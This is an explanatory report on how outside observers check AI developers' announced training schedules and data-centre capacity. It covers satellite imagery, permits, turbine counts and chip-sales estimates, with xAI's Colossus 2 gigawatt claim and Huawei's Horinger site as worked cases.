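# Checking announced AI training schedules and computing capacity from public evidence

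## What developers announce and what outsiders can see

On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where his company xAI trains its Grok models, had become the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Two days later the research institute Epoch AI replied that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of its chips at full power and would probably not reach a gigawatt until May, according to ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026).

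Developers of large AI models often announce dates for starting and finishing training, opening data centres and releasing models, and they state how many chips or how much electricity they have. Investors, governments and forecasters use these figures to judge how fast AI is advancing, but very few people outside the companies can enter a data centre and count the chips. Outsiders rely on satellite images, permits, financial filings, chip sales and the companies' own remarks. Their estimates range from good to very rough, partly because "training", "finished", "capacity" and "gigawatt" each have several meanings, and announcements seldom specify which one applies.

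### What "training" covers

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up. A training run is one continuous effort to do this on a set of chips, from the first update of the weights to the last. The work usually starts with pretraining, which is usually the longest stage, where the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Post-training then fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the weights shift towards whatever succeeded. Pretraining alone produces a system that continues text, which post-training turns into something a company can sell.

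A developer can truthfully say "training is finished" when pretraining ends, although months of work may remain. It can say so again when fine-tuning ends and staff have a usable assistant, and again when reinforcement learning ends. If safety testers then find a fault and engineers train the model further to remove it, the last update moves to a later date. Training often continues even after release, as developers keep post-training the same pretrained model and sell the result as a new version.

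The start of training is no clearer, because a company that announces it has begun training its next model may mean either the large run or the experiments that prepare for it. Before a long pretraining run, developers train many smaller models to find out which methods work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calling such experiments essential before a company commits to the large run.

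Grok 5 is an example. In January 2026 xAI stated that training had begun, as DonanımHaber's *xAI, gigavat ölçekli Colossus 2 süper bilgisayarını hizmete aldı* reported. By May xAI belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX described Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog. Neither statement names a stage of training, so both can be true of one long pretraining run, of pretraining in January and reinforcement learning in May, or of a run that engineers abandoned and started again.

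### From a building to a model

An observer estimates how much computation went into a model by starting with a building and working through a chain of quantities. Several of these quantities have similar names, and confusing them produces errors larger than many of the disagreements between observers.

Facility power is the electrical power of the whole data centre. IT power is the part available to the computers after cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. A data centre with one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or MW) of facility power has about 833 MW for its computers at a ratio of 1.2 and about 714 MW at 1.4.

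The power a company reports for a cluster depends on which equipment it counts. In its S-1, SpaceX described the first cluster at Colossus 2 as having about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) interprets that figure as the power of the AI servers alone. Adding 14 percent for the rest of the computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power, and applying the 1.4 ratio to that would give about 335 MW for the whole facility.

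A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.3 takes one FLOP, and adding 0.4 to the result takes another. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Computing capacity is the number of operations per second that a site's or company's chips could perform at their peak. One Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies bought in large numbers, peaks at about 2×10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit number format. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 8,000 years to perform the operations in Grok 4's training run.

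Because chips differ, observers convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit performance. Each GB200 processor at Colossus 2 counts as about two and a half H100s, so 110,000 of them make about 278,000 H100-equivalents. The unit covers peak arithmetic but leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal when a model answers users. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for that kind of work, which its *Our latest work* (2026) describes as going beyond FLOP per second.

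The full chain runs as follows.

| Link | What it is | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Location, buildings, owner | Usually visible |
| Facility power | Power of the whole data centre | Usually visible, through generators, substations and cooling equipment |
| IT power | Power available to the computers | Sometimes disclosed, otherwise an estimate |
| Chips | Type and number | Sometimes disclosed |
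| Operations per second | Peak speed of all the chips together | Visible in data sheets for each type of chip; for a site, only as certain as the chip count |
| Share given to one run | Portion of the chips working on one model | Hidden |
| Duration | Time from first to last update | Usually hidden, sometimes disclosed in part |
| Utilisation | Share of peak speed that the run achieves, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs | Usually hidden |
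| Training compute | Total operations, in FLOP | Usually hidden, sometimes disclosed |
| Model | The product that came out of the run | Sometimes disclosed |
| Release | The day customers can use it | Visible |

Outsiders can see the data center building and the finished AI product, but they have to estimate most of what happens in between. How much they can learn from the building is disputed. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts can hardly determine the number, type or power consumption of the chips from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that no image shows the chips, but argues that images are still useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity.

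The compute used in a training run can depend more on what outsiders can't see, such as the share of chips used and the length of the run, than on what they can. The 278,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could perform about 5.5×10²⁰ operations per second. The building would look the same from above whether a developer used half of them for a 60-day run or all of them for a 100-day run. At 40 percent utilisation, the first run would total about 5.7×10²⁶ FLOP and the second about 1.9×10²⁷, more than three times as much.

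Developers probably rarely give every chip to one training run. Epoch AI examined spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took a small share of research and development compute at all three. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, takes another large portion. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI counts $4.1 billion for research and development compute and infers $2.7 billion for inference, both from press reports of the company's finances. When a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, the developer may not control the chips that run it and may be unable to move them to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

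### Who is watching

Epoch AI publishes its estimates and the formulas behind them for anyone to reuse. At launch, its public database of data centres covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. An institute of this kind depends on being cited and believed, which gives it reason both to seek attention and to correct mistakes publicly. For instance, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April it pushed back its timeline for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, after a post by the cloud company Oracle implied that only 200 MW was operating there.

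SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells the kind of data that Epoch AI gives away. Its model of the data centre industry is available to paying subscribers, and its newsletter shows samples. In one issue, which OODA Loop reproduced in part, the firm said its proprietary data had "called the Oracle deals many months ahead of the announcement". Clients invest on such predictions, so the firm has a strong incentive to be right. It has an equally strong incentive to publicise its successes, and readers without a subscription cannot check the model. SynMax, which sells analysis of satellite images to energy traders, and Aterio, which sells data on data centres and electricity demand, are in a similar position. Their customers pay for early information, and what they release publicly is a by-product. It can still be useful, as when Epoch AI learned of a data centre called Goodnight from Aterio.

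These observers also depend on one another. The Federation of American Scientists' study draws on Epoch's database, and its author worked on that database as a fellow, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

Journalists add original reporting, especially on finances, but they also work fast. One day after Musk's post, The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches world’s first Gigawatt AI supercluster* repeated the one-gigawatt figure as fact and placed xAI ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic on that basis. Several articles like this are not independent confirmations, because they all rely on the same post.

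Lenders and regulators can demand documents that nobody else gets. SpaceX borrowed $40 billion to buy chips, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД*. Lenders on that scale will want to know whether the chips have arrived and are working, but they have no reason to share the answer. Regulators do publish, but they ask about exhaust fumes, grid load and investors' risks, and computing comes up only in passing. In March 2026, Mississippi's environmental regulator permitted 41 permanent generators, totaling roughly 1.2 gigawatts, for Colossus 2. By mid-May SpaceX had installed none of them, and the site ran on an estimated 59 other turbines that Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted in satellite images. The permit records only what the company may install, so outsiders can't use it to determine how many chips are running.

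### Who the announcements are for

Developers address their announcements mainly to investors, engineers they hope to hire, customers and rivals, rather than to forecasters. Each of these audiences gives them a reason to announce large capacity figures and early dates. DonanımHaber noted that Musk's gigawatt post came right after xAI had closed a $20 billion funding round. Customers who plan to rent capacity want to hear that it will exist, researchers may prefer an employer with more chips, and a rival that believes it has fallen behind may change its plans.

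Early announcements tend to describe hopes, though this does not make them false. The Federation of American Scientists found that Khazna, a builder in the United Arab Emirates, had announced that a data centre's steel structures were complete, while images from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", and notes that early announcements can serve as publicity.

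Developers also withhold information with the same audiences in mind. A formal filing is better evidence than a social media post because a company that misleads investors in a filing risks lawsuits, but the company still chooses much of what the filing includes. An earlier draft of SpaceX's S-1 put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, but the published version omitted the figure, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Which developer uses which part of a rented data centre is often secret too.

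### Capacity planned, built and in use for training

Much of the confusion about announcements comes from failing to distinguish between the computing capacity a company plans, the capacity it has built, and the capacity it is using to train a model.

Plans are the easiest to announce and vary most in firmness. *Elon Is Doing It Again*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter by Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), reports that in November 2026 SpaceX's estimate for 2027 was about 13 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues had identified more than 9 gigawatts at particular sites and saw 3.6 gigawatts under construction. They think 13 gigawatts is possible, but quoting that figure as capacity SpaceX already has would greatly overstate what exists.

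Satellite images and permits are most useful for establishing how much capacity has been built. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November, with about 1,037 MW of IT power and 1,925 MW planned for 2028. Colossus 2 is second, with about 946 MW of a planned 1,531 MW. These figures measure the power the sites could draw, which is the same whether they are busy or half idle. A finished building also provides no computing capacity until its chips are installed. ServerNews cautions that walls have gone up at SpaceX's newest sites where there was bare ground a few months ago, but outsiders cannot be sure that the racks of chips are in place.

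Claims about how much capacity is in use for training matter most for judging progress on the next model, but they have the least evidence behind them. Around the turn of the year, Musk said that a third building would bring xAI's training capacity to nearly two gigawatts, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Is Turning ‘Colossus’ Data Center Into a 2-Gigawatt AI Behemoth*. "Training" described the intended use, which later changed. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of the older Colossus 1, which Epoch AI estimates at about 276,000 H100-equivalents. Musk rented it out for inference because its mixture of chips was inefficient for training Grok, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*.

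Colossus 2 now has at least three users: Anthropic, the coding-software company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division. The S-1 passage that Willison quoted mentions both the training of Grok 5 and the rental to Anthropic. It gives the rental price, $1.25 billion a month for capacity across both sites, but no chip count for either company.

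## From satellite images and permits to power and chips

Nearly all the electricity that computers draw turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. After finding a data centre, Epoch AI's researchers measure its cooling equipment, calculate from that how much power the computers inside could draw, and estimate how many chips that power could run. They then compare the result with permits, company statements and other equipment on the site.

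### Finding a site

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts. These sources often give only a county or town, so the researchers search satellite images of the area by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings' design from an Amazon data centre they had studied in Indiana. They find some sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in New Albany, Ohio, they found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

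The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free, frequent images at ten metres per pixel, sharp enough to show when a builder clears land or finishes a roof. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes commercial images at 30 centimetres per pixel or finer. A recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so observers buy them sparingly, and even a closely watched site can go weeks without a new one. When Epoch AI updated its page on Colossus 2 on 12 August 2026, its latest image was from 23 June.

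### Equipment and permits

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a warehouse of the same size has only lorries and loading areas around its edges. Cooling units are usually rectangular with fans on top, though the fans sometimes show up only as dark holes. Backup generators, which mostly burn diesel, are plain boxes in a row beside the building. The substation, where power arrives from the grid, is typically a grey slab with transformers and cables on it. In China, however, it is often inside a building of its own, and in the United Arab Emirates operators may put it indoors because of the heat.

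The type of cooling matters as much as the number of units. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller has many small fans that blow air across coils of refrigerant. An air-cooled condenser can have fans as large as a cooling tower's but evaporates no water, so each fan removes much less heat.

Permits add details missing from satellite images. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the permit file gives the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often buy enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, in which case the generators' combined power gives an estimate of facility power. Epoch AI warns that backup is sometimes much smaller, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Permit applications may also contain blueprints, the planned number of buildings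 and the owner's name.

A company may install more or less equipment than its permit allows. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first data centre in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. xAI removed the extra turbines after public complaints.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type and from features that an analyst can measure in an image, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. Two formulas turn the prediction into power:

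IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × ratio of facility power to IT power at peak

The cooling system also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity is somewhat larger than the power the computers draw. Dividing that capacity by the cooling overhead corrects for this.

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well the first step can work. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these measurements, the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document for the site lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute equal one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat. The permit figure is therefore 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is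 within one percent of the model's prediction.

Estimating the computers' power from cooling capacity is much less certain, even at Omaha. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building at 79 MW of IT power. At the default ratio of total power to IT power for a company like Google, 1.2, the whole building would draw about 95 MW. Seven such towers could remove more than twice that much heat, so treating cooling capacity as a direct measure of the computers' power would have overestimated it by a factor of more than two. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for hotter chips than those it started with.

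### From megawatts to chips

With an estimate of IT power, Epoch AI calculates the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's published power rating for one AI chip. The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers. Where Epoch AI lacks a data sheet for the server, it multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover both overheads, a figure taken from an Nvidia system. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would then need 1,740 watts of IT power, and a site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 57,000 of them.

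The formula requires knowing which type of chip the data centre uses, which is usually not disclosed. Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, assuming that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mixture of the two latest generations of Google's own chips. Some of the ownership estimates come from earlier analysis of data centres, so using them here could be circular. Epoch AI says it uses only the parts of the estimates that do not come from that analysis.

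A wrong guess about the chip can throw off an estimate of computing capacity more than miscounting a fan. Epoch AI gives every building at Omaha the same 79 MW, but it puts the first, which opened in April 2024, at about 40,000 H100-equivalents, the third, from June 2026, at about 111,000, and the fifth, which it expects in July 2028, at about 401,000. The tenfold difference between the first and fifth buildings comes entirely from assumptions about the chips.

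Even when a company names its chips, two conventions can each double an estimate of its computing capacity. Nvidia's data sheets normally give a peak speed that applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero, so Epoch AI halves it. Nvidia also calls a module containing two B200 chips a GB200, while industry sources often use that name for a single chip, so "50,000 GB200s" can mean 50,000 or 100,000 chips.

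### Six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence where it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, it had six figures for facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports of the site's capacity. Others came from two of Epoch AI's own models, one based on the cooling equipment (rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each) and the other on the number of chips.

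Epoch AI chose 147 MW over the midpoint of the range, about 165 MW, because it judged 147 MW the most trustworthy value and the most consistent with the rest. In general, it trusts a calculation from a known number of chips more than one from cooling equipment, but it can seldom make the chip-based calculation.

The plan for Abilene has eight buildings, according to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, so a difference of 51 MW per building adds up to about 0.41 GW across the campus. The lowest of the six estimates would give the campus 1.11 GW, the highest 1.52 GW, and Epoch AI's choice 1.18 GW. The 0.41 GW gap is about the capacity of a large data centre, even though Abilene is one of the best-documented sites in the world.

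### How large the errors are

The specifications of cooling products suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on operating conditions such as fan speed, which an image cannot show. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had some other reference value, the predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of it. Epoch AI also calculates that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is about 71 to 140 MW. According to PurePC, the corresponding range in late 2025 was slightly wider, at 66 to 150 percent of the estimate.

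These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher at first, and Epoch AI then adjusted the model using the same reference data, along with theoretical considerations. A model tends to do well on the cases used to tune it. Some of the reference values are also estimates, such as IT power calculated from a number of chips, so agreement with them shows that the two methods are consistent but is only indirect evidence that either is right. Better evidence would come from sites where Epoch AI published its estimate before the owner disclosed the capacity.

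Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts for one building. The researchers noticed something was wrong because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. The estimate was several times too high, and an overestimate of 50% would have been harder to spot.

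The Federation of American Scientists tried the approach on Colossus 1. A trained image analyst identified the cooling towers, chillers, turbines and substations, and reported that Epoch AI's calculations put the site between about 200 and 500 MW. The analyst found this "in line with" a published capacity of 300 MW, but a range that wide is consistent with many other figures. The 300 MW also appears to be only the grid supply that xAI had requested from the local utility, and the site had gas turbines as well. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* adds 198 MW of turbines to the 300 MW from the grid, for a total of about 500 MW, the top of the range.

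In the same study, the Federation of American Scientists had more success estimating the capacity of a substation. The utility had published the capacity of one substation at Colossus 1 as 150 MW, and a newer one looked about the same size in the images, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched what the utility had announced for the site. The Federation concluded that satellite images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes on the outside. It also doubted that analysts could find data centres without some idea of where to look.

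### The gigawatt at Colossus 2

In a January post, Musk claimed a gigawatt for Colossus 2, called the site "operational" and promised an upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Epoch AI replied with a satellite image that marked which cooling equipment was working and which was still under construction. ITC.ua reported that the working equipment could handle about 350 MW, too little for 550,000 chips even in winter, when cold air makes cooling easier.

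SemiAnalysis, which tracks the site with its own satellite images, later reached a similar figure. The firm's estimate for January was 0.4 gigawatts, according to *Colossus Илона Маска растёт на глазах* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. Some of the press reported the opposite of what Epoch AI found. Komersant.ua's *Musk's company is the first in the world* said Epoch AI's analysts had found that xAI had passed one gigawatt.

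Musk and Epoch AI may not have meant the same kind of power. Musk did not say in his post whether the gigawatt referred to the chips, the building or the electricity supply, or whether all of it was already running. The table compares several readings, using the 210 MW of "compute power" that SpaceX later disclosed for the first cluster, the 340 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and Cleanview's count of 495 MW of turbines for Colossus 2 in late 2025.

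| Possible meaning of "gigawatt" | Approximate value around January 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI servers running at Colossus 2 | 210 MW |
| IT power of Colossus 2 | 239 MW |
| Facility power of Colossus 2, at a ratio of 1.4 | 335 MW |
| Working cooling at Colossus 2 | 350 MW |
| Turbines supplying Colossus 2 | 495 MW |
| IT power of both Colossus sites | 579 MW |
| Facility power of both sites, at a ratio of 1.4 | 811 MW |
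| Electricity supply of both sites, from turbines and the grid | 1,000 MW |
| AI servers for all 550,000 planned chips | 1,050 MW |

Only the last two readings come to a gigawatt. The first counts a second data centre several miles away as part of the cluster. The other counts the cluster xAI planned to build. In the first phase, each chip and its share of the server drew about 1.9 kilowatts, and at that rate 550,000 chips would need 1,050 MW. If Musk meant the finished design, his number was reasonable, but most of the cluster was not yet "operational". The post was inaccurate for Colossus 2 as it stood in January under every reading.

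Epoch AI probably meant total facility power, which its database tracked for each site at launch in November 2025, before it moved to IT power. Measured in facility power, its forecast of May held up. Epoch AI now puts the site's IT power at 490 MW on 6 April and 946 MW on 15 June. If facility power is 1.4 times IT power, it would have risen from about 690 to about 1,320 MW, passing a gigawatt between those dates. IT power was still slightly below a gigawatt at the August update. The site had not reached the 1.5 gigawatts that Musk promised for April on either measure, and Epoch AI expects it to reach that much IT power in February 2027.

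SpaceX's filing also gives a rare check on an estimate Epoch AI had already published. Cooling capacity should fall between IT power and facility power, or between 239 and 335 MW for the first cluster. Epoch AI's January figure of 350 MW was slightly above that range, so if anything it was too high. This comparison is valid only if the first cluster was the only one running in January, as Epoch AI infers from the images and Musk's posts.

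The 946 MW figure is less independent than it looks because it is derived from a SpaceX filing. The filing implied at least 830 MW for the AI servers once the next phase was complete, and multiplying that by 1.14 gives 946 MW. Epoch AI also calculated how much IT power the site could support in June, and got lower figures of about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the turbines. It accepted the company's figure because the outdoor equipment could support most of it.

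The number of chips is also uncertain. The figures in the same filing add up to at least 440,000 chips, which corresponds to Epoch AI's figure of 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, but Cleanview reports roughly 550,000 chips. The two counts can hardly both be right for the same date, and satellite images can't resolve the difference.

### The turbines at Southaven

Gas turbines give a second way to test the claim. In the first half of 2026, Colossus 2 got no electricity from the grid and relied on turbines at a former power station in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi. The computers could not draw more power than the turbines produced, apart from short bursts from batteries.

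SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* (2025) reported seven turbines of 35 MW each in operation there, or 245 MW in total. Cleanview counted 27 turbines with 495 MW by late 2025 and an estimated 59 with about 1.3 GW in mid-May 2026. About 500 MW of that had been added since March, so the turbines had a capacity of roughly 800 MW before the spring. They therefore could not have supplied a gigawatt in January, regardless of the state of the cooling.

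By May the turbines could probably supply enough power. At a ratio of 1.4, turbines with a capacity of 1.3 gigawatts would support about 930 MW of IT power, close to Epoch AI's figure for June. This assumes that every turbine was running at full power with none in reserve, so the real limit may have been lower. The agreement is stronger evidence than a second count of the same fans would be, because the turbines are separate equipment from the coolers and a different organisation counted them.

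Official counts lagged behind. When civil rights and environmental groups sued xAI in April 2026, they believed that Southaven had 33 turbines. Mississippi's regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview found 59 a few weeks later. Some of the difference is real growth, since xAI was adding turbines throughout the spring. The permits were no help, because the regulator exempts turbines on trailers for up to a year. (The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that federal law allows no such exemption.)

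Turbine counts may soon be less useful for estimating Colossus 2's power supply, because more of it could come from the grid. On 29 November 2026 Musk wrote that a new connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, would bring the site almost another gigawatt. The Authority has given no capacity or date for the connection, and its last documented approval was for over 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

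### Where the method fails

Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. One of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space, but for now it hides a good deal of capacity at one of the largest owners of AI chips. Data centres under 100 MW are another gap because they attract less news coverage, and there are enough of them to matter in total.

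A building's power does not show who uses it, and in China even the owner can be a guess. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 221 MW of IT power and about 123,000 H100-equivalents, "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. An estimate of ByteDance's computing capacity could change substantially depending on whether it includes this site.

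American local governments differ in whether and how they publish permits, and practices vary even more between countries. Where permits are not published, observers can still measure what stands on a site, but they know much less about what the owner will add, especially before construction begins.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

The Horinger data centre, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of how far the method can go with few documents. Huawei owns it and makes its chips. Epoch AI put the site's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's in a report by Ben Cottier on 6 November 2026, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises.

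Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a campus with three zones. It leaves out the northern zone because only the western and southern ones have the dense cooling that AI chips require. The researchers used satellite images to judge whether each building was operating. In March 2026, the images showed water vapour above the cooling towers of Building 1. Building 4 also had towers, but there was no vapour above them and a crane still stood over the building. The researchers did not count it as operational until May, when streaks of colour in the images showed that some fans were turning, and cars had appeared outside. By August, they counted three buildings as operational.

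Epoch AI estimated 286 MW for those three and a fourth that was nearly ready, based on the cooling equipment. It compared this with the capacity of the substation, 304 MW, and of the backup generators, 230 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The estimate is 6 percent below the substation's capacity and 24 percent above the generators'. A substation can have spare capacity and generators may cover only part of a site, so neither comparison is exact, but they make an error on the scale of Fairwater's unlikely.

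The evidence for the number of chips is weaker. Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are occupied, a rate reported for the whole Horinger development zone, which may not hold for Huawei's buildings. It appears to have applied this rate to 286 MW to get the 216 MW of IT power it lists for the four buildings. The three in operation have 170 MW. Epoch AI then uses Huawei's chip sales to estimate that they contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together worth about 81,000 H100-equivalents. If the racks were full, the same reasoning would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

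Even that would be only about 10 percent of Colossus 2, so a fairly large error in the occupancy rate would not change the main finding. Power alone is a poor guide to computing capacity. Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's IT power but less than 9 percent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips perform fewer operations per watt. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, which accounts for almost all of the difference.

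### How much of the world is covered

Epoch AI's database reached 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimate for December is 46 percent, with an interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because the world total is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that total from chip sales, and an error in it would change the estimated share even if the data on every site were right.

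The database is a skewed sample because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, accepts smaller ones outside the United States to improve the balance between countries, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Adding up a company's sites in the database therefore gives a minimum for its capacity, with an unknown amount missing. Total world capacity could be 1.3 to 3.3 times what the database contains.

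## From filings, contracts and chip sales to computing capacity

A second way to estimate computing capacity is to work out how many chips were sold. Chip makers publish their revenue every quarter, and dividing it by the price of a chip gives a rough number. Purchase disclosures and press reports indicate who bought the chips. This method includes chips in buildings that nobody has found on a satellite image, but it doesn't show where the chips are. Some may still be in a warehouse, and they add to the buyer's capacity only once they are delivered and installed.

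### From revenue to chips

The basic formula is short:

Chips sold = revenue from one type of chip ÷ average price of that chip

Nvidia is the easiest case because it reports revenue from computing equipment separately from networking. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of this revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It then splits the hardware revenue among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors when it reports earnings.

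In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia had about $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the GB200s at Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 chip sells for $33,000 to $42,000, so $11 billion would buy between 262,000 and 333,000 of them, or about 296,000 at a mid-range price. If each is equivalent to two and a half H100s, that is about 750,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1.9 kilowatts, as in the first phase of Colossus 2, the servers would need about 560 MW. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, these would have been running by about the end of April 2025.

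The price per chip is the least reliable number in this calculation. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and analysts' estimates for a rack range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. Part of that price covers cables and switches, which Nvidia counts as networking. Other companies assemble some of the servers, so Nvidia doesn't receive the money for the remaining parts of those servers. Epoch AI started from a range of $35,000 to $40,000 and widened it in a way it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

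Totals given by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model of chip sales. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and six million Blackwells, excluding China in both cases. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so his six million are three million chips by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Hopper comparison is not fully independent, because Epoch AI had already adjusted its Hopper prices partly in response to Huang's figures. The Blackwell estimate is about 15 percent below Huang's total. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, or that the average Blackwell cost less than it assumed.

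Estimates for the other chip makers need more assumptions. Google does not publish how many of its own chips, called TPUs, it makes, so Epoch AI starts from what Google pays Broadcom, which helps design the chips and has them made. It estimates that total and divides it by a price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates.

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. Large Trainium data centres set a minimum for the number of chips, but the central estimate depends on indirect evidence. The cooling model also can't measure Amazon's standard data centres, so both methods are weak for Amazon.

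### From sales to owners and working chips

When Epoch AI launched its sales database, it estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that chip makers had delivered more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. A second database divides the chips among owners, using chip makers' comments on their customers, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It assigns a significant minority of the chips to "Other", which includes smaller cloud companies and national laboratories.

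Epoch AI recalculates each company's total many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges, and publishes the median and the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. It warns in its *FAQ* that when two companies' intervals overlap, it isn't necessarily uncertain which company has more. For example, if one company bought 20 percent of Nvidia's chips and another bought 15 percent, overestimating Nvidia's sales would make both totals too high, but the first company would still own more.

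Epoch AI uses the capacity of xAI's operating data centres as a proxy for its chip purchases. The resulting estimate of how many chips xAI owns therefore cannot be used as an independent check on the satellite estimates of Colossus, because both are based on the same buildings.

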